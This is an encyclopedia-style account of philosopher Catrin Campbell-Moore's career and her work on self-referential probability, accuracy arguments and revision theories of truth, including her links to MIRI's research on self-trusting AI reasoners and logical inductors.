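# Catrin Campbell-Moore: Career and Work in Logic and Formal Epistemology

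## Education and academic posts

Catrin Campbell-Moore is Senior Lecturer in Philosophy at the University of Bristol in England. She works on logic and formal epistemology, often on questions that involve both. She studied mathematics and philosophy at Oxford, then wrote her doctorate at the University of Munich on sentences about their own probability. Before joining Bristol, she held a research fellowship at Corpus Christi College, Cambridge.

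### Ideas behind the work

Epistemology is the study of knowledge and justified belief. Formal epistemologists use logic and mathematics to study these. They model a believer, state conditions that a rational believer should meet, and prove what follows. Much of the field is about uncertainty. While a traditional epistemologist might ask whether someone who has read the forecast knows that it will rain, a formal epistemologist is more likely to ask how confident the forecast should make her and how that confidence should fit with her other beliefs.

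A credence, the usual measure of confidence, is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A credence of 1 is certainty that the statement is true, 0 is certainty that it is false, and 1/2 is the natural credence that a fair coin will land heads. Credences belong to a particular believer, unlike other kinds of probability, such as the share of heads in a long run of tosses. In her doctoral thesis, *Self-Referential Probability* (2016), Campbell-Moore is concerned with credences throughout. She attaches probabilities to sentences, whereas mathematicians more often attach them to events, meaning sets of possible outcomes. This matters for her subject because a sentence can refer to itself, and a set of outcomes has no comparable structure.

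Probabilism is the view that a rational agent's credences obey the axioms of probability. For sentences, the axioms require that no credence is below 0, that every logical truth has credence 1, and that when two statements φ and ψ cannot both be true, the credence in "φ or ψ" is the sum of the credences in each. The credences in a statement and its negation must therefore add up to 1. If probabilism is right, someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it will not is irrational.

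Philosophers have defended the view in two main ways. The first is about betting. If this person treats her credences as fair prices, she will pay 70 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 50 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it does not. She has spent £1.20 and exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 20 pence whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. The second is an accuracy argument, which derives a rule of rationality from the aim of having credences close to the truth. To measure inaccuracy, count a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, and add up the squared distances between the credences and those values. Credences of 0.7 and 0.5 score 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it stays dry. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4, which obey the axioms, score 0.32 and 0.72, so they are closer to the truth in either case. On this measure, for every set of credences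 that breaks the axioms there is another set that is closer to the truth in all circumstances, and this is not so for any set that obeys them. In their simple form, both arguments assume that the truth of a statement does not depend on anyone's credence in it. That assumption is reasonable for rain, but Campbell-Moore's doctoral work is about statements for which it fails.

Those statements are modelled on the liar paradox, which arises from a sentence λ that says "λ is not true". If λ is true, then things are as it says, so λ is not true. If λ is not true, then things are again as it says, so λ is true. Both cases lead to a contradiction, and the reasoning uses little beyond ordinary logic and the principle that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it says.

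One way to avoid the liar paradox is to ban sentences about the truth of sentences in the same language. Many logicians find this too restrictive and work with "type-free" languages, which allow such sentences, and then look for something else to give up. An example is the revision theory of truth, which the philosophers Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta developed independently. Campbell-Moore (2019) explains in *Limits in the Revision Theory* that one starts with a guess about which sentences are true, applies the principle above to get a new guess, and repeats the step indefinitely. "Snow is white" counts as true from the first step onward, while the liar flips between true and not true at every step. Replacing "is true" in the liar with "has a credence of at least 1/2" gives a typical sentence of the kind she studied in Munich.

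### Oxford

Campbell-Moore's first degree is the MMathPhil, Oxford's four-year master's course in mathematics and philosophy. Her University of Bristol staff page, *Dr Catrin Campbell-Moore*, lists the degree without a year. The earliest dated record of it is a Cambridge list from October 2015, when she had nearly finished her doctorate.

Campbell-Moore's interest in truth and paradox goes back to Oxford. In the preface to her thesis, she thanks Volker Halbach, an Oxford philosopher known for his work on formal theories of truth, for supervising her before the doctorate and teaching her "much of what I know about truth". She also thanks Robin Knight, an Oxford mathematician, for teaching her how to do research, and the members of the university's philosophy of mathematics seminar.

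### Munich

She did her doctorate at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy (MCMP), a research centre at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) in Munich. Researchers there apply logic, probability theory and other mathematics to philosophical questions, from the nature of truth to the workings of science. Hannes Leitgeb, an Austrian philosopher with doctorates in mathematics and philosophy, founded the centre. According to his *Curriculum Vitae and List of Publications* (2026), he took up his Munich chair and the direction of the centre on 1 October 2010. He had won an Alexander von Humboldt Professorship that February, a German award worth €3.5 million in his case. Before moving to Munich, he spent five years at Bristol, first as Reader and then as Professor, in the departments of philosophy and mathematics.

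Leitgeb, the centre's director, supervised the thesis, and Campbell-Moore credits him with "the original idea and motivation" for it. In 2003 he had published a paper with Halbach, whose student she had been, and the mathematician Philip Welch on how to interpret a language in which necessity, like truth, is a property of sentences. An early chapter of the thesis takes up the corresponding question for probability. His "On the Probabilistic Convention T" (2008) explored the requirement that an agent have the same credence in a sentence as in the claim that the sentence is true. "From Type-Free Truth to Type-Free Probability" followed in 2012, and one of her chapters extends ideas from it. The other half of the thesis concerns what rationality demands of credences, and Leitgeb had worked on this too. In 2010 he and Richard Pettigrew had published "An Objective Justification of Bayesianism",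 a two-part accuracy argument for probabilism. He had therefore written on both paradox and rational credence before she arrived, but how the two subjects bear on each other remained largely open.

The centre had people on both sides of that question. Campbell-Moore especially thanks Johannes Stern, whose treatment of introspection she adapted, for many discussions of the work. She belonged to a reading group on formal epistemology and imprecise probability, which models a state of belief as a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Its members included Seamus Bradley, Conor Mayo-Wilson, Aidan Lyon and Gregory Wheeler. She also spent two months in Buenos Aires with Eduardo Barrio and the logic group there. The German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) paid for the stay through a project called "Modality, Truth and Paradox". The rest of her funding came from the Humboldt Foundation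 through Leitgeb's professorship.

Her preface does not give a starting date for the doctorate, but it lists talks she gave on the work in thirteen cities before she finished, including Bristol and Cambridge, where she would hold her next two jobs. The project also produced two journal articles in 2015. One became the basis of the thesis's third chapter. The other, listed in the entry *Catrin Campbell-Moore* on the Swiss philosophy portal Philosophie.ch, was "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence? A Reply to Caie (2013)", in *The Philosophical Review*. The journal is among the most selective in the discipline, and publishing there before completing a doctorate is unusual. The second part of the thesis grew out of the reply to Caie.

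The oral examination took place on 28 January 2016. Leitgeb was the first examiner, and Stephan Hartmann, a philosopher of science and co-director of the centre, was the second. The title page of the finished thesis is dated 6 July 2016. Her German degree is a Dr.phil., the equivalent of a PhD. She has kept a connection with the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, whose page *Dr. Catrin Campbell-Moore* lists her as an External Fellow.

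### Cambridge

She had already been in Cambridge for some months by the time of the examination. *Fellows of the Colleges* (2015), the Cambridge University Reporter's official list as of 1 October 2015, includes her among the new Fellows of Corpus Christi College and gives her degree as MMathPhil.

The post was a Stipendiary Research Fellowship, a position for early-career researchers in which the college itself pays the salary. An advertisement that Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation circulated a year earlier, *Stipendiary Research Fellowship in Logic (among other things) at Corpus Christi College*, seems to be for this post. It predates the election and so names no one, but the college, field and starting date all match. It invited applications by 29 October 2014 for a three-year fellowship starting on 1 October 2015. Outside candidates had to work in logic, plant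 sciences, cellular physiology, or Anglo-Saxon, Norse and Celtic studies, and could have completed no more than five years of research. The stipend was about £18,000, with rooms in college or an allowance towards living out. Fellows sat on the college's governing body and could teach up to six hours a week for extra pay.

She stayed for one year of the three. Corpus Christi College's annual magazine for members, *The Letter* (2016), reported her departure "after just one year" for a post at Bristol, and said the college had therefore elected two new stipendiary Research Fellows instead of the usual one. The Cambridge University Reporter's *College Notices* (2016) announced both elections on 29 June 2016, with effect from 1 October, so Corpus must have known by the end of June that she was leaving. Her name was no longer on the college's list of Fellows for 1 November 2016.

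The Cambridge fellowship appears to be the only postdoctoral post Campbell-Moore held, since she took it up before her Munich examination and left it for Bristol. She did some of her research on the revision theory during that year. In a note to *Limits in the Revision Theory*, which the journal received on 28 July 2016, she acknowledges the Humboldt Foundation for the part of the work she did in Munich and the college for the part she did in Cambridge.

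### Bristol

Campbell-Moore almost certainly moved to Bristol in the autumn of 2016, though her staff page gives no starting date. The first dated event that places her there is a talk she gave at Oxford on 30 January 2017. *Catrin Campbell-Moore*, a page on the University of Oxford's talks website, lists her affiliation for the talk as Bristol. Halbach was one of the organisers, and the subject was again limits in the revision theory. The journal accepted her paper on that subject on 11 December 2016, and the printed version carries a Bristol address, but this is weaker evidence because the article did not appear until 2018 and she could have supplied the address at any point before then.

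She was a lecturer at Bristol before she became Senior Lecturer, the next grade up in the British system. The University of Bristol confirms her current title but gives no date for the promotion.

Campbell-Moore held a Research Fellowship from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, from 1 September 2019 to 31 August 2022. These fellowships let established academics set aside some of their usual duties to work on their own projects. She was principal investigator of the project, "Undermining Beliefs and Imprecise Probabilities". "Undermining" refers to cases in which adopting a degree of belief gives someone reason to abandon it, a problem she first encountered in her thesis.

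The University of Bristol also lists five theses under her supervision. Two, "On 'Probability'" and "Deference Principles for Imprecise Probabilities", are on probability. A deference principle requires an agent to match her credences to those of someone better placed to judge, such as an expert or her own better-informed future self. Such a principle is harder to state when the expert has a set of probability functions rather than one. The other three theses are on logic and the philosophy of mathematics. "Rigour, Proof and Soundness" and "The epistemology of meta-theoretic properties of mathematical theories" both concern how mathematicians can know that their methods are reliable. A meta-theoretic property belongs to a theory as a whole, such as being free of contradiction. "Metasemantics and fuzzy mathematics" combines the question of what gives words their meanings with a kind of mathematics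 in which an object can belong to a set to some degree.

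## The doctoral work on sentences about their own probability

Campbell-Moore's thesis opens with a case adapted from one by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she is useless at pretending. She will therefore get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2.

Most of the thesis is about a sentence with the same structure, π, which says "the probability of π is not at least 1/2". If probability here means an agent's credence, π is true exactly if her credence in it is below 1/2. Unlike the liar paradox, this does not lead to a contradiction by itself. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in π has a low credence in a true sentence, and someone with 0.8 has a high credence in a false one. A problem arises when the agent also knows what her credences are.

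### The contradiction

The introspection principle requires an agent to be certain of what her own credences are. If her credence in a sentence is at least 1/2, she is certain that it is at least 1/2, and if it is below 1/2, she is certain of that. If an agent satisfies this principle and the axioms of probability, what is her credence in π?

- Suppose it is at least 1/2. By introspection, she is certain that it is at least 1/2. This is exactly what π denies, so her credence in not-π is 1. By the axioms, her credence in π is then 0, which is not at least 1/2.
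- Suppose it is below 1/2. By introspection, she is certain that it is below 1/2. This is exactly what π says, so her credence in π is 1, which is not below 1/2.

The argument assumes only a small part of probabilism, namely that the agent has the same credence in provably equivalent sentences and credence 0 in the negation of anything she is certain of.

In 2005, Andy Egan and Adam Elga responded to cases like Alice's by arguing that a rational person never believes that her own opinions on a matter are reliably wrong, so Alice should not accept the description of her situation. Campbell-Moore points out that this response does not work for π. The equivalence between π and the claim about its probability is a theorem of arithmetic, so an agent who doubts it has to doubt elementary arithmetic.

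### Why she keeps such sentences

Logicians have two ways to ban sentences about their own probability. They can set up a hierarchy of languages, each of which can describe only the probabilities of sentences lower down. Or they can treat "the probability that … is at least 1/2" as an operator, a phrase that attaches to a sentence as "not" does. Both still allow claims about credences in claims about credences. But Campbell-Moore objects that neither works well for general claims such as "Artemisa is certain that Chris has some non-extremal degrees of belief" (credences other than 0 and 1), which is about all the sentences Chris has opinions on. To express such claims, she makes probability a predicate that applies to code numbers for sentences. A standard result called the diagonal lemma guarantees that any language with such a predicate and some basic arithmetic also contains π.

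Her other main reason comes from ordinary speech. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2015) imagines a candidate called Smith who says while campaigning that he has little confidence in anything the next Prime Minister says that day. Smith does not know that he will win. His remark is about itself only because he does, so no rule of grammar could have identified it as self-referential in advance. Saul Kripke made the same point about truth in 1975. The argument from ordinary speech is perhaps the more persuasive of her reasons, since it does not depend on wanting a particular kind of formal language.

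### Restating introspection

Her repair keeps the idea behind introspection but changes the wording. It follows Johannes Stern, who had argued that principles about necessity should quote and unquote sentences only through the word "true". Under the new principle, if it is *true* that the agent's credence in a sentence is at least 1/2, she is certain that it is, and if it is *true* that her credence is not at least 1/2, she is certain of that.

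Nothing changes for sentences about the weather, but the result for π depends on the theory of truth. In the Kripke-style theory she prefers here, neither "the probability of π is at least 1/2" nor its negation counts as true, so the principle does not apply and neither half of the contradiction can be derived.

Campbell-Moore proved that, in her models, the restated principle holds in exactly those structures where agents know their own credences in the ordinary sense. It therefore seems to capture the original idea, even though it could look like a trick because it implies nothing about the one sentence that caused the problem. The restated principle is still only as good as the theory of truth it relies on. A rival repair, by Paul Christiano and co-authors, needs no truth predicate and instead makes introspection approximate.

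### Ranges of values and sets of functions

The repair needs an account of when sentences like π are true. Campbell-Moore starts from possible worlds. Suppose an urn holds equal numbers of red, blue and yellow balls, and someone draws one and tells an agent only that it is not yellow. The agent gives weight 1/2 to the world where the ball is red and 1/2 to the world where it is blue. The agent's credence in any sentence is the total weight of the worlds where that sentence is true. For π this is circular, since whether π is true in a world depends on the agent's credence in π in that world.

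Campbell-Moore proves that this circular definition has no solution in classical logic if the agents know their own credences. It also has none if there are finitely many worlds, or if the weights obey the usual addition rule for infinite collections of worlds, provided that arithmetic has its standard meaning. She does not simply drop introspection, since that would still leave most of the familiar models without an interpretation.

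She therefore adapts three theories of truth, each of which gives up something different. Kripke's theory starts with no verdicts and adds them in steps. Sentences that do not mention truth or probability get theirs from the facts, then sentences about those sentences get theirs, and so on. Suppose an agent gives weight 1/3 to each of three worlds, and that so far a sentence is true in one, false in another and undecided in the last. Its probability will end up between 1/3 and 2/3, inclusive. "Its probability is at least 0.3" is therefore already true and "its probability is at least 0.7" already false, while "its probability is at least 0.5" is still undecided. Verdicts never change once given, so the process reaches a point where further steps add nothing. By then ordinary sentences have a single probability, but π has no verdict in any world, and its probability is the whole range from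 0 to 1.

Campbell-Moore gives up part of classical logic. The liar sentence λ also gets the range from 0 to 1, and so does "λ or not λ", which the axioms of probability require to have probability 1. In return, she obtains a complete set of axioms, provided one allows a rule for drawing a general conclusion from infinitely many instances.

The supervaluational version, also in Kripke's style, gives "λ or not λ" probability 1. It counts a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of filling in the missing verdicts, and "λ or not λ" is true whether λ is filled in as true or false. An "or" sentence can therefore be true when neither of its parts is. Probabilities are given by a set of probability functions, as in imprecise probability. Suppose an agent knows everything else, and the set contains one function that gives π probability 0 and another that gives it 1. If her credence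 in π is 0, π is true and 1 would be better, but if it is 1, π is false and 0 would be better. Neither function is stable by itself, but each is best according to the other. In general, every function in a stable set is best according to some function in the set.

Here Campbell-Moore gives up the single credence, and treats this as a new argument for imprecise probability. The usual argument is that scant evidence does not justify a precise number. Alice's evidence is not scant, since she knows exactly how her boss will decide, but no precise number suits her. Campbell-Moore returned to the idea at Bristol.

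### The revision theory and its limits

Her version of the revision theory keeps classical logic and ordinary probability functions, but replaces the idea of a single correct interpretation with an endless sequence of hypotheses. Under one rule for moving from each hypothesis to the next, which comes from Leitgeb, the new probability of a sentence is the share of earlier stages at which it was true. If the first hypothesis is that the liar sentence is not true, the sequence begins as follows.

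| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The liar is | true | false | true | false | true | false |
| Share of true stages so far | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/2 |

The shares tend to 1/2. In *Limits in the Revision Theory*, Campbell-Moore finds the same values for a variant of π that says its own probability is at most 1/2, when the starting guess is 0. For a sentence that says its probability is at most 0.2, the shares tend to 0.2.

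The claim that "0 = 0" is true, that it is true that it is true, and so on without end, has infinitely many steps. Each finite stage may count only finitely many of them as true, so the sequence has to continue with a stage ω that comes after all the finite ones. Stage ω has no immediate predecessor to revise, so such "limit" stages need a separate rule. Under the traditional rule, a sentence whose value has stopped changing before the limit stage keeps that value.

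This makes sense for truth, but probabilities can approach a value without ever settling on it. For example, suppose the initial guess makes the sentence "the probability that 0 = 0 is 1" false. The sentence is true at every later stage, so its probabilities are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. These approach 1 but never reach it, so the traditional rule would allow any value at stage ω.

Campbell-Moore's solution carries over more than settled values. A property of hypotheses is closed if hypotheses that have it can never converge to one that lacks it. Under her rule, a closed property that holds from some stage onward must also hold at the limit. "The probability is between 0.99 and 1" is closed, as is the same claim for any narrower interval ending at 1. These claims all eventually hold in the example, so the probability at stage ω must be 1. "The probability is below 1" holds at every stage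 before ω, but it is not closed, so it does not carry over. She shows that some hypothesis always satisfies the rule. Obeying the axioms of probability is a closed property, so the rule preserves coherence at the limit without a special clause.

The rule narrows down the hypotheses but doesn't always leave just one. At stage ω the liar must be either true or false, and nothing determines which. At later stages, the rule can even fail to give the liar probability 1/2. The count of true stages restarts after every limit, so the proportion of true stages swings widely again, and at a limit of limits it no longer fixes a single value. She suggests solving this by ignoring finitely many stages after each limit. The frequency rule also has little to do with most credences. "The coin lands heads" is true at every stage or at none, so its probability is 1 or 0. For credences she uses a different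 revision rule, which uses the weighted worlds again.

### Semantic probability and Horsten's axioms

She took the frequency idea further with Leon Horsten, then her colleague at Bristol, and Leitgeb in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (2019). The ordinary revision theory classes the liar as paradoxical, along with sentences that are false only at rare intervals. The three wanted to tell these apart by how often they are true across the whole sequence, including the stages after ω. They take finite samples of stages from anywhere in the sequence and work out the share of each sample in which a sentence is true. If that share is close to some number in enough samples, that number is the sentence's probability. They use an ultrafilter, a mathematical device, to define which collections of samples count as enough.

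The method gives a value even to a sentence that switches between true and false at stages 3, 9, 27 and so on, so that the frequency with which it is true never settles down. With a suitable ultrafilter, the method also satisfies Leitgeb's Probabilistic Convention T, which fixes the liar's probability at exactly 1/2. The liar is equivalent to "the liar is not true", so its probability is 1 minus the probability that it is true. The convention makes the liar's probability equal to the probability that it is true, so both must be 1/2. Other values can depend on the choice of ultrafilter, and there may be no good reason to prefer one over another. Campbell-Moore and colleagues present the paper as an improvement on her earlier proposal. They say that these "semantic probabilities" are not credences, but suggest that a rational agent who knows them might match her credences to them.

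Horsten and Leitgeb later returned to credences with Cezary Cieśliński, a philosopher in Warsaw. Their paper *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) keeps classical logic and uses no truth predicate. Their basic system, RKf, combines ordinary axioms of probability with a rule that anything provable in the system has probability 1. A stronger system, RKσ, also has an addition rule for infinite collections. RKσ is consistent, but it proves that some number lacks a certain property while also proving, for each number, that it has the property. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb consider this almost as bad as a contradiction and recommend RKf.

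RKf is inconsistent with the introspection axiom that an agent who is certain of something is certain that she is certain of it. The converse can be added safely. Cieśliński and colleagues also cite a theorem about deference principles from Campbell-Moore's thesis. Suppose an agent defers to an expert, and let π now be the sentence "the expert's credence in π is below 1/2". On the supposition that the expert's credence in π is below 1/2, the agent's should be below 1/2 too. But π is true on that supposition, so her credence should be 1. (If she gives π credence 0, the opposite supposition leads to the same kind of conflict.) So the problem also arises when an agent reasons about someone else's credences. Campbell-Moore rewords introspection to save it, while Cieśliński and his co-authors keep the simpler language and do without introspection.

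### Can incoherent credences be rational?

The philosopher Michael Caie drew a more radical conclusion in 2013. The usual accuracy argument for the axioms compares sets of credences while holding the facts fixed. Caie argued that this is the wrong comparison for sentences like π, because an agent's credence in π determines whether π is true. In his view, she should ask how accurate each set would be if she adopted it.

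Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in π and 1 in not-π. Since π is true only if her credence in it is below 1/2, π is false. She is exactly right about not-π and off by 1/2 about π, so her total squared error is 1/4. Coherent credences have the form x and 1 − x. If x is at least 1/2, π is false and both credences are off by x, so the total squared error is 2x², which has a minimum of 1/2 at x = 1/2. If x is below 1/2, π is true and both are off by 1 − x, so the total is above 1/2. The best coherent pair therefore has twice the error of her incoherent pair, which adds up to 3/2.

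By the usual argument, credences of 1/4 and 3/4 are better than Caie's 1/2 and 1 because they score lower whether π is false (1/8 against 1/4) or true (9/8 against 5/4). But no one can get the 1/8, because an agent who lowers her credence in π to 1/4 makes π true and so scores 9/8.

Much of Campbell-Moore's case against him, first in *The Philosophical Review* and then in her thesis, rests on what else his criterion requires. It gives strange advice about some sentences that depend on an agent's credences. Campbell-Moore shows that it can require different credences in logically equivalent sentences. For a simple case, let φ be the sentence "the probability of 'φ or φ' is at most 0.9". The most accurate credences are 1 in φ and 0.9 in "φ or φ", with an error of 0.01, while equal credences have an error of at least 0.02.

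The accuracy criterion can also require negative credences. Consider a sentence that is true exactly if one's credence in it is above −0.1 and below 1/2. A credence of −0.1 makes the sentence false and has a squared error of 0.01, while every credence between 0 and 1 has a squared error of at least 0.25. In other cases, the criterion requires an agent to be mistaken about her own credences. Its requirements can also depend on how inaccuracy is measured, and they differ from those of the corresponding criterion for bets.

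Campbell-Moore herself proposes that an agent should judge possible credences from the standpoint of her current ones. If Alice knows that her credence is 0.3, she can see that she will be promoted, so 1 looks best. But once her credence is 1, she can see that she won't be promoted, so 0 looks best. In this "undermining scenario", her credence goes back and forth much as the liar does in the revision theory. Campbell-Moore takes this similarity as a sign that her theories of meaning can describe rational agents. Like Caie, she rejects classical probabilism, but "in a more cautious way", by asking for coherence with a non-classical logic.

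Campbell-Moore advises agents not to use their credences as betting prices in these cases. An agent who did so would lose at least 50 pence on a £1 ticket, whatever her credence in π. If her credence is below 1/2, π is true, and someone can buy from her, at a price matching her credence, a ticket that pays £1 if π is true. If it is 1/2 or more, π is false, and someone can sell her the same ticket at that price. Since every credence leads to a loss, the loss is hard to see as evidence that any particular credence is irrational.

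A defender of Caie could reply that negative credences are easy to rule out by requiring all credences to lie between 0 and 1. The other odd results involve sentences designed to reward odd credences, so good advice about them might well be odd too. The defender could also challenge Campbell-Moore on Alice's case. Caie's criterion gives Alice definite advice, while under the alternative an agent with precise credences would have to keep changing them. The alternative also requires Alice to ignore an effect of her credence that she knows about, which seems hard to justify if accuracy is the goal.

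The best reply probably starts from the agent's credences of 1/2 and 1. She is certain that π is false, but gives it credence 1/2 only because a lower credence would make it true. She is choosing her credence as one might sensibly choose an action, which is a strange way to form a belief because she has conclusive evidence about π and does not follow it. Whether this makes her irrational depends on whether the aim of accuracy is to fit one's credences to the facts or to end up with accurate credences by any means. The accuracy argument was not designed to distinguish these aims.

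## Contacts with AI safety research

Campbell-Moore's doctoral subject overlaps with part of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm. She has taken part in at least three meetings connected with the field: a workshop in Oxford in 2013, a conference in Cambridge in 2015, and a workshop in Cambridge that almost certainly took place in 2017. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, ran the first and helped organise the second. Its researchers had encountered the same paradox as she had, but for different reasons.

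### Why the paradox mattered to MIRI

MIRI's researchers considered an AI that improves itself by rewriting its own code or building a successor, but makes a change only if it can prove that the change is safe. The new version will act on its own proofs, so the AI must prove that whatever the new version proves is true. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove even that its own proofs never lead to a contradiction. An AI built in the obvious way could therefore trust only successors with weaker mathematics than its own, so the mathematics would get weaker with each generation. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

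One idea was to use probability in place of proof, since an AI that cannot prove its reasoning is sound might still be confident in it. Such an AI needs credences about its own credences. If its language also includes some arithmetic, it can express π, a sentence equivalent to the claim that π's probability is not at least 1/2. This leads to the contradiction between introspection and the axioms of probability.

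In 2013 Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, found a way round this and worked it out with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* presents the result as a "loophole" in a 1936 theorem of Alfred Tarski's, which implies that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate. The four showed that such a language can contain its own probability function, provided that what it implies about the function's values is slightly imprecise.

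### Introspection with a margin

Their version of introspection applies only to open intervals, which exclude their endpoints. If an agent's credence in a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, she is certain that it does.

Her credence in π can then only be 1/2. If it were below 1/2, it would lie in an open interval that ends at 1/2, so she would be certain that it is below 1/2 and her credence in π would have to be 1. If it were above 1/2, it would lie in an open interval that starts at 1/2, so she would be certain that π is false and her credence in it would have to be 0. But every open interval that contains 1/2 also contains values on both sides of it. If her credence is exactly 1/2, she is certain that it is between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.4999 and 0.5001, without having to be certain that it is at least 1/2. She can therefore have credence 1/2 that it is very slightly below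 1/2, which would make π true.

The agent's errors about her own credences are never large. If her credence in a sentence is above 0.6, it lies in an open interval that starts at 0.6, so she is certain that it is above 0.6 and gives no credence to its being between 0.4 and 0.6.

The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists but not how to compute it. The result therefore did not provide a design for an AI, and it did not by itself remove the Löbian obstacle.

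Campbell-Moore had consulted the draft by 10 June 2013. In her thesis, she calls the result interesting but prefers her own repair, which restates introspection with a truth predicate. Christiano and his co-authors keep classical logic and give π a single credence, but they weaken introspection for every sentence. Their principle alone does not guarantee that someone whose credence in rain is exactly 1/2 is certain of having exactly that credence. Campbell-Moore's principle does guarantee this when her agents know their own credences, but her preferred Kripke-style theory assigns π the range from 0 to 1 rather than a single credence.

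The 2013 draft objects that the languages of such theories of truth cannot express that a sentence is undefined, and that many useful claims turn out undefined along with the paradoxical ones. The objection is serious if the aim is to build a machine, which can do little with a credence of "somewhere between 0 and 1". A small margin of error makes almost no difference to a computer, since it stores most numbers approximately anyway. But if the aim is to understand introspection, Campbell-Moore's repair has the advantage of explaining why exact introspection should hold for rain, where it seems plainly right, and fail for π.

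Campbell-Moore also writes in the thesis that the four were interested because they come from computer science and believe that self-referential probability "might have a role to play in the development of artificial intelligence". She neither endorses nor disputes this belief. Her own reasons for studying self-referential sentences concern language and rationality. She adds that they are a "stress test" for theories of probability, because a theory that can cope with them is robust.

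### The three meetings

The Oxford meeting, the fifth "Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection", ran from 23 to 29 November 2013. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists eleven participants, including Campbell-Moore, who was then a doctoral student in Munich. Yudkowsky and Bárász also attended, as did Gregory Wheeler, a member of her Munich reading group. The topics were agents that reason about themselves, probabilistic logic, and how to assign initial probabilities to logical statements. Participants in a Berkeley workshop the following month developed some of the results further. Wheeler attended that workshop too, but Campbell-Moore is not listed as a participant. MIRI does not record what each person contributed in Oxford.

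The Cambridge conference, "Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence", ran from 13 to 19 May 2015. The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price organised it for the university's philosophy faculty, with MIRI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity's survival. CSER's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence (Workshop)* describes the subject as agents whose confidence about what they will decide affects their decision. This resembles the case of Alice, whose promotion depends on how confident she is of getting it.

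MIRI (2015) lists Campbell-Moore among twenty confirmed speakers, who also included Patrick LaVictoire of MIRI and the philosopher James Joyce, a leading defender of accuracy arguments. The list gives no talk titles, and hers does not seem to be publicly available. Afterwards, MIRI named six items from the conference that dealt directly with its technical agenda: five talks by MIRI researchers, associates or past workshop participants, and a public lecture by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Campbell-Moore's talk was not among them, but MIRI wrote that there were "at least six", so the omission is weak evidence about what she discussed.

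The third meeting was a one-day workshop at Trinity College, Cambridge. CSER's *Artificial Intelligence, Decision Theory, and Severe Uncertainty (Workshop)* gives the date as 17 March, without a year, and lists Campbell-Moore's talk as "Risk Avoidance Can't be Accurate". CSER and the university's School of Arts and Humanities jointly funded the workshop. The other speakers included Ahmed, Price and Richard Bradley, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who spoke on "Deciding with Confidence". Campbell-Moore's title does not mention AI and suggests a talk about attitudes to risk and the accuracy of beliefs, on which she has also published.

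The workshop of 17 March almost certainly took place in 2017. Price gave a joint talk there with Yang Liu, and his email of 5 October 2015 described Liu as newly arrived in Cambridge, which rules out any year before 2016. Campbell-Moore is listed as a Bristol speaker, which suggests a later year than 2016, because she was still a fellow in Cambridge that March. The workshop is also missing from a CSER list covering May 2017 to July 2018, and 17 March fell on a weekend in both 2018 and 2019.

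### Logical uncertainty

One of the Oxford topics, how to assign probabilities to logical statements, is a different problem from self-reference. It concerns logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic or mathematics already settles but the reasoner has not worked out. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic. Under the axioms of probability, a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so anyone certain of those rules must also be certain of the digit. But a sensible person who hasn't calculated it would have a credence of about 1/10.

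This digit does not depend on anyone's credence, and a reasoner who could calculate without limit could work it out. But an agent who knows all of arithmetic still has no stable credence in the sentence π if she also knows her own credences exactly.

Both problems arise together for a reasoner that is a computer program. Its credences are the program's outputs, so a question about its own credence today is a mathematical question that it may not have finished working out. Garrabrant and colleagues, all then at MIRI, studied such reasoners, which they call logical inductors.

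A logical inductor works like a market. Each day it sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence, and this price is its credence in the sentence. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. Traders may use any strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this condition. If a simple procedure generates a series of theorems, for example, the inductor comes to price each new one close to $1, often long before the prover reaches it. Otherwise a trader could exploit the market by repeatedly buying shares in the theorems at low prices.

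Their self-knowledge theorem is about the inductor's credences about its own prices. It applies to any rule that picks a sentence and a range of prices for each day, provided a computer can follow the rule quickly. If the price of the day's sentence is inside or outside the range by at least a small margin, the inductor is almost certain which is the case. Both the margin and the remaining doubt shrink towards zero over time. This resembles the principle of Christiano and his co-authors, except that a program can achieve it and the certainty is only approximate.

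The margin again deals with the paradox. Suppose each day has its own sentence, "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If the prices stayed near 40 cents, the sentences would be true, and a trader could keep buying shares worth $1 for 40 cents. If the prices stayed near 60 cents, the sentences would be false, and a trader could keep selling worthless shares at that price. The prices therefore converge to 50 cents. With a threshold of 20 cents, they converge to 20 cents, much like the frequencies in Campbell-Moore's revision sequence.

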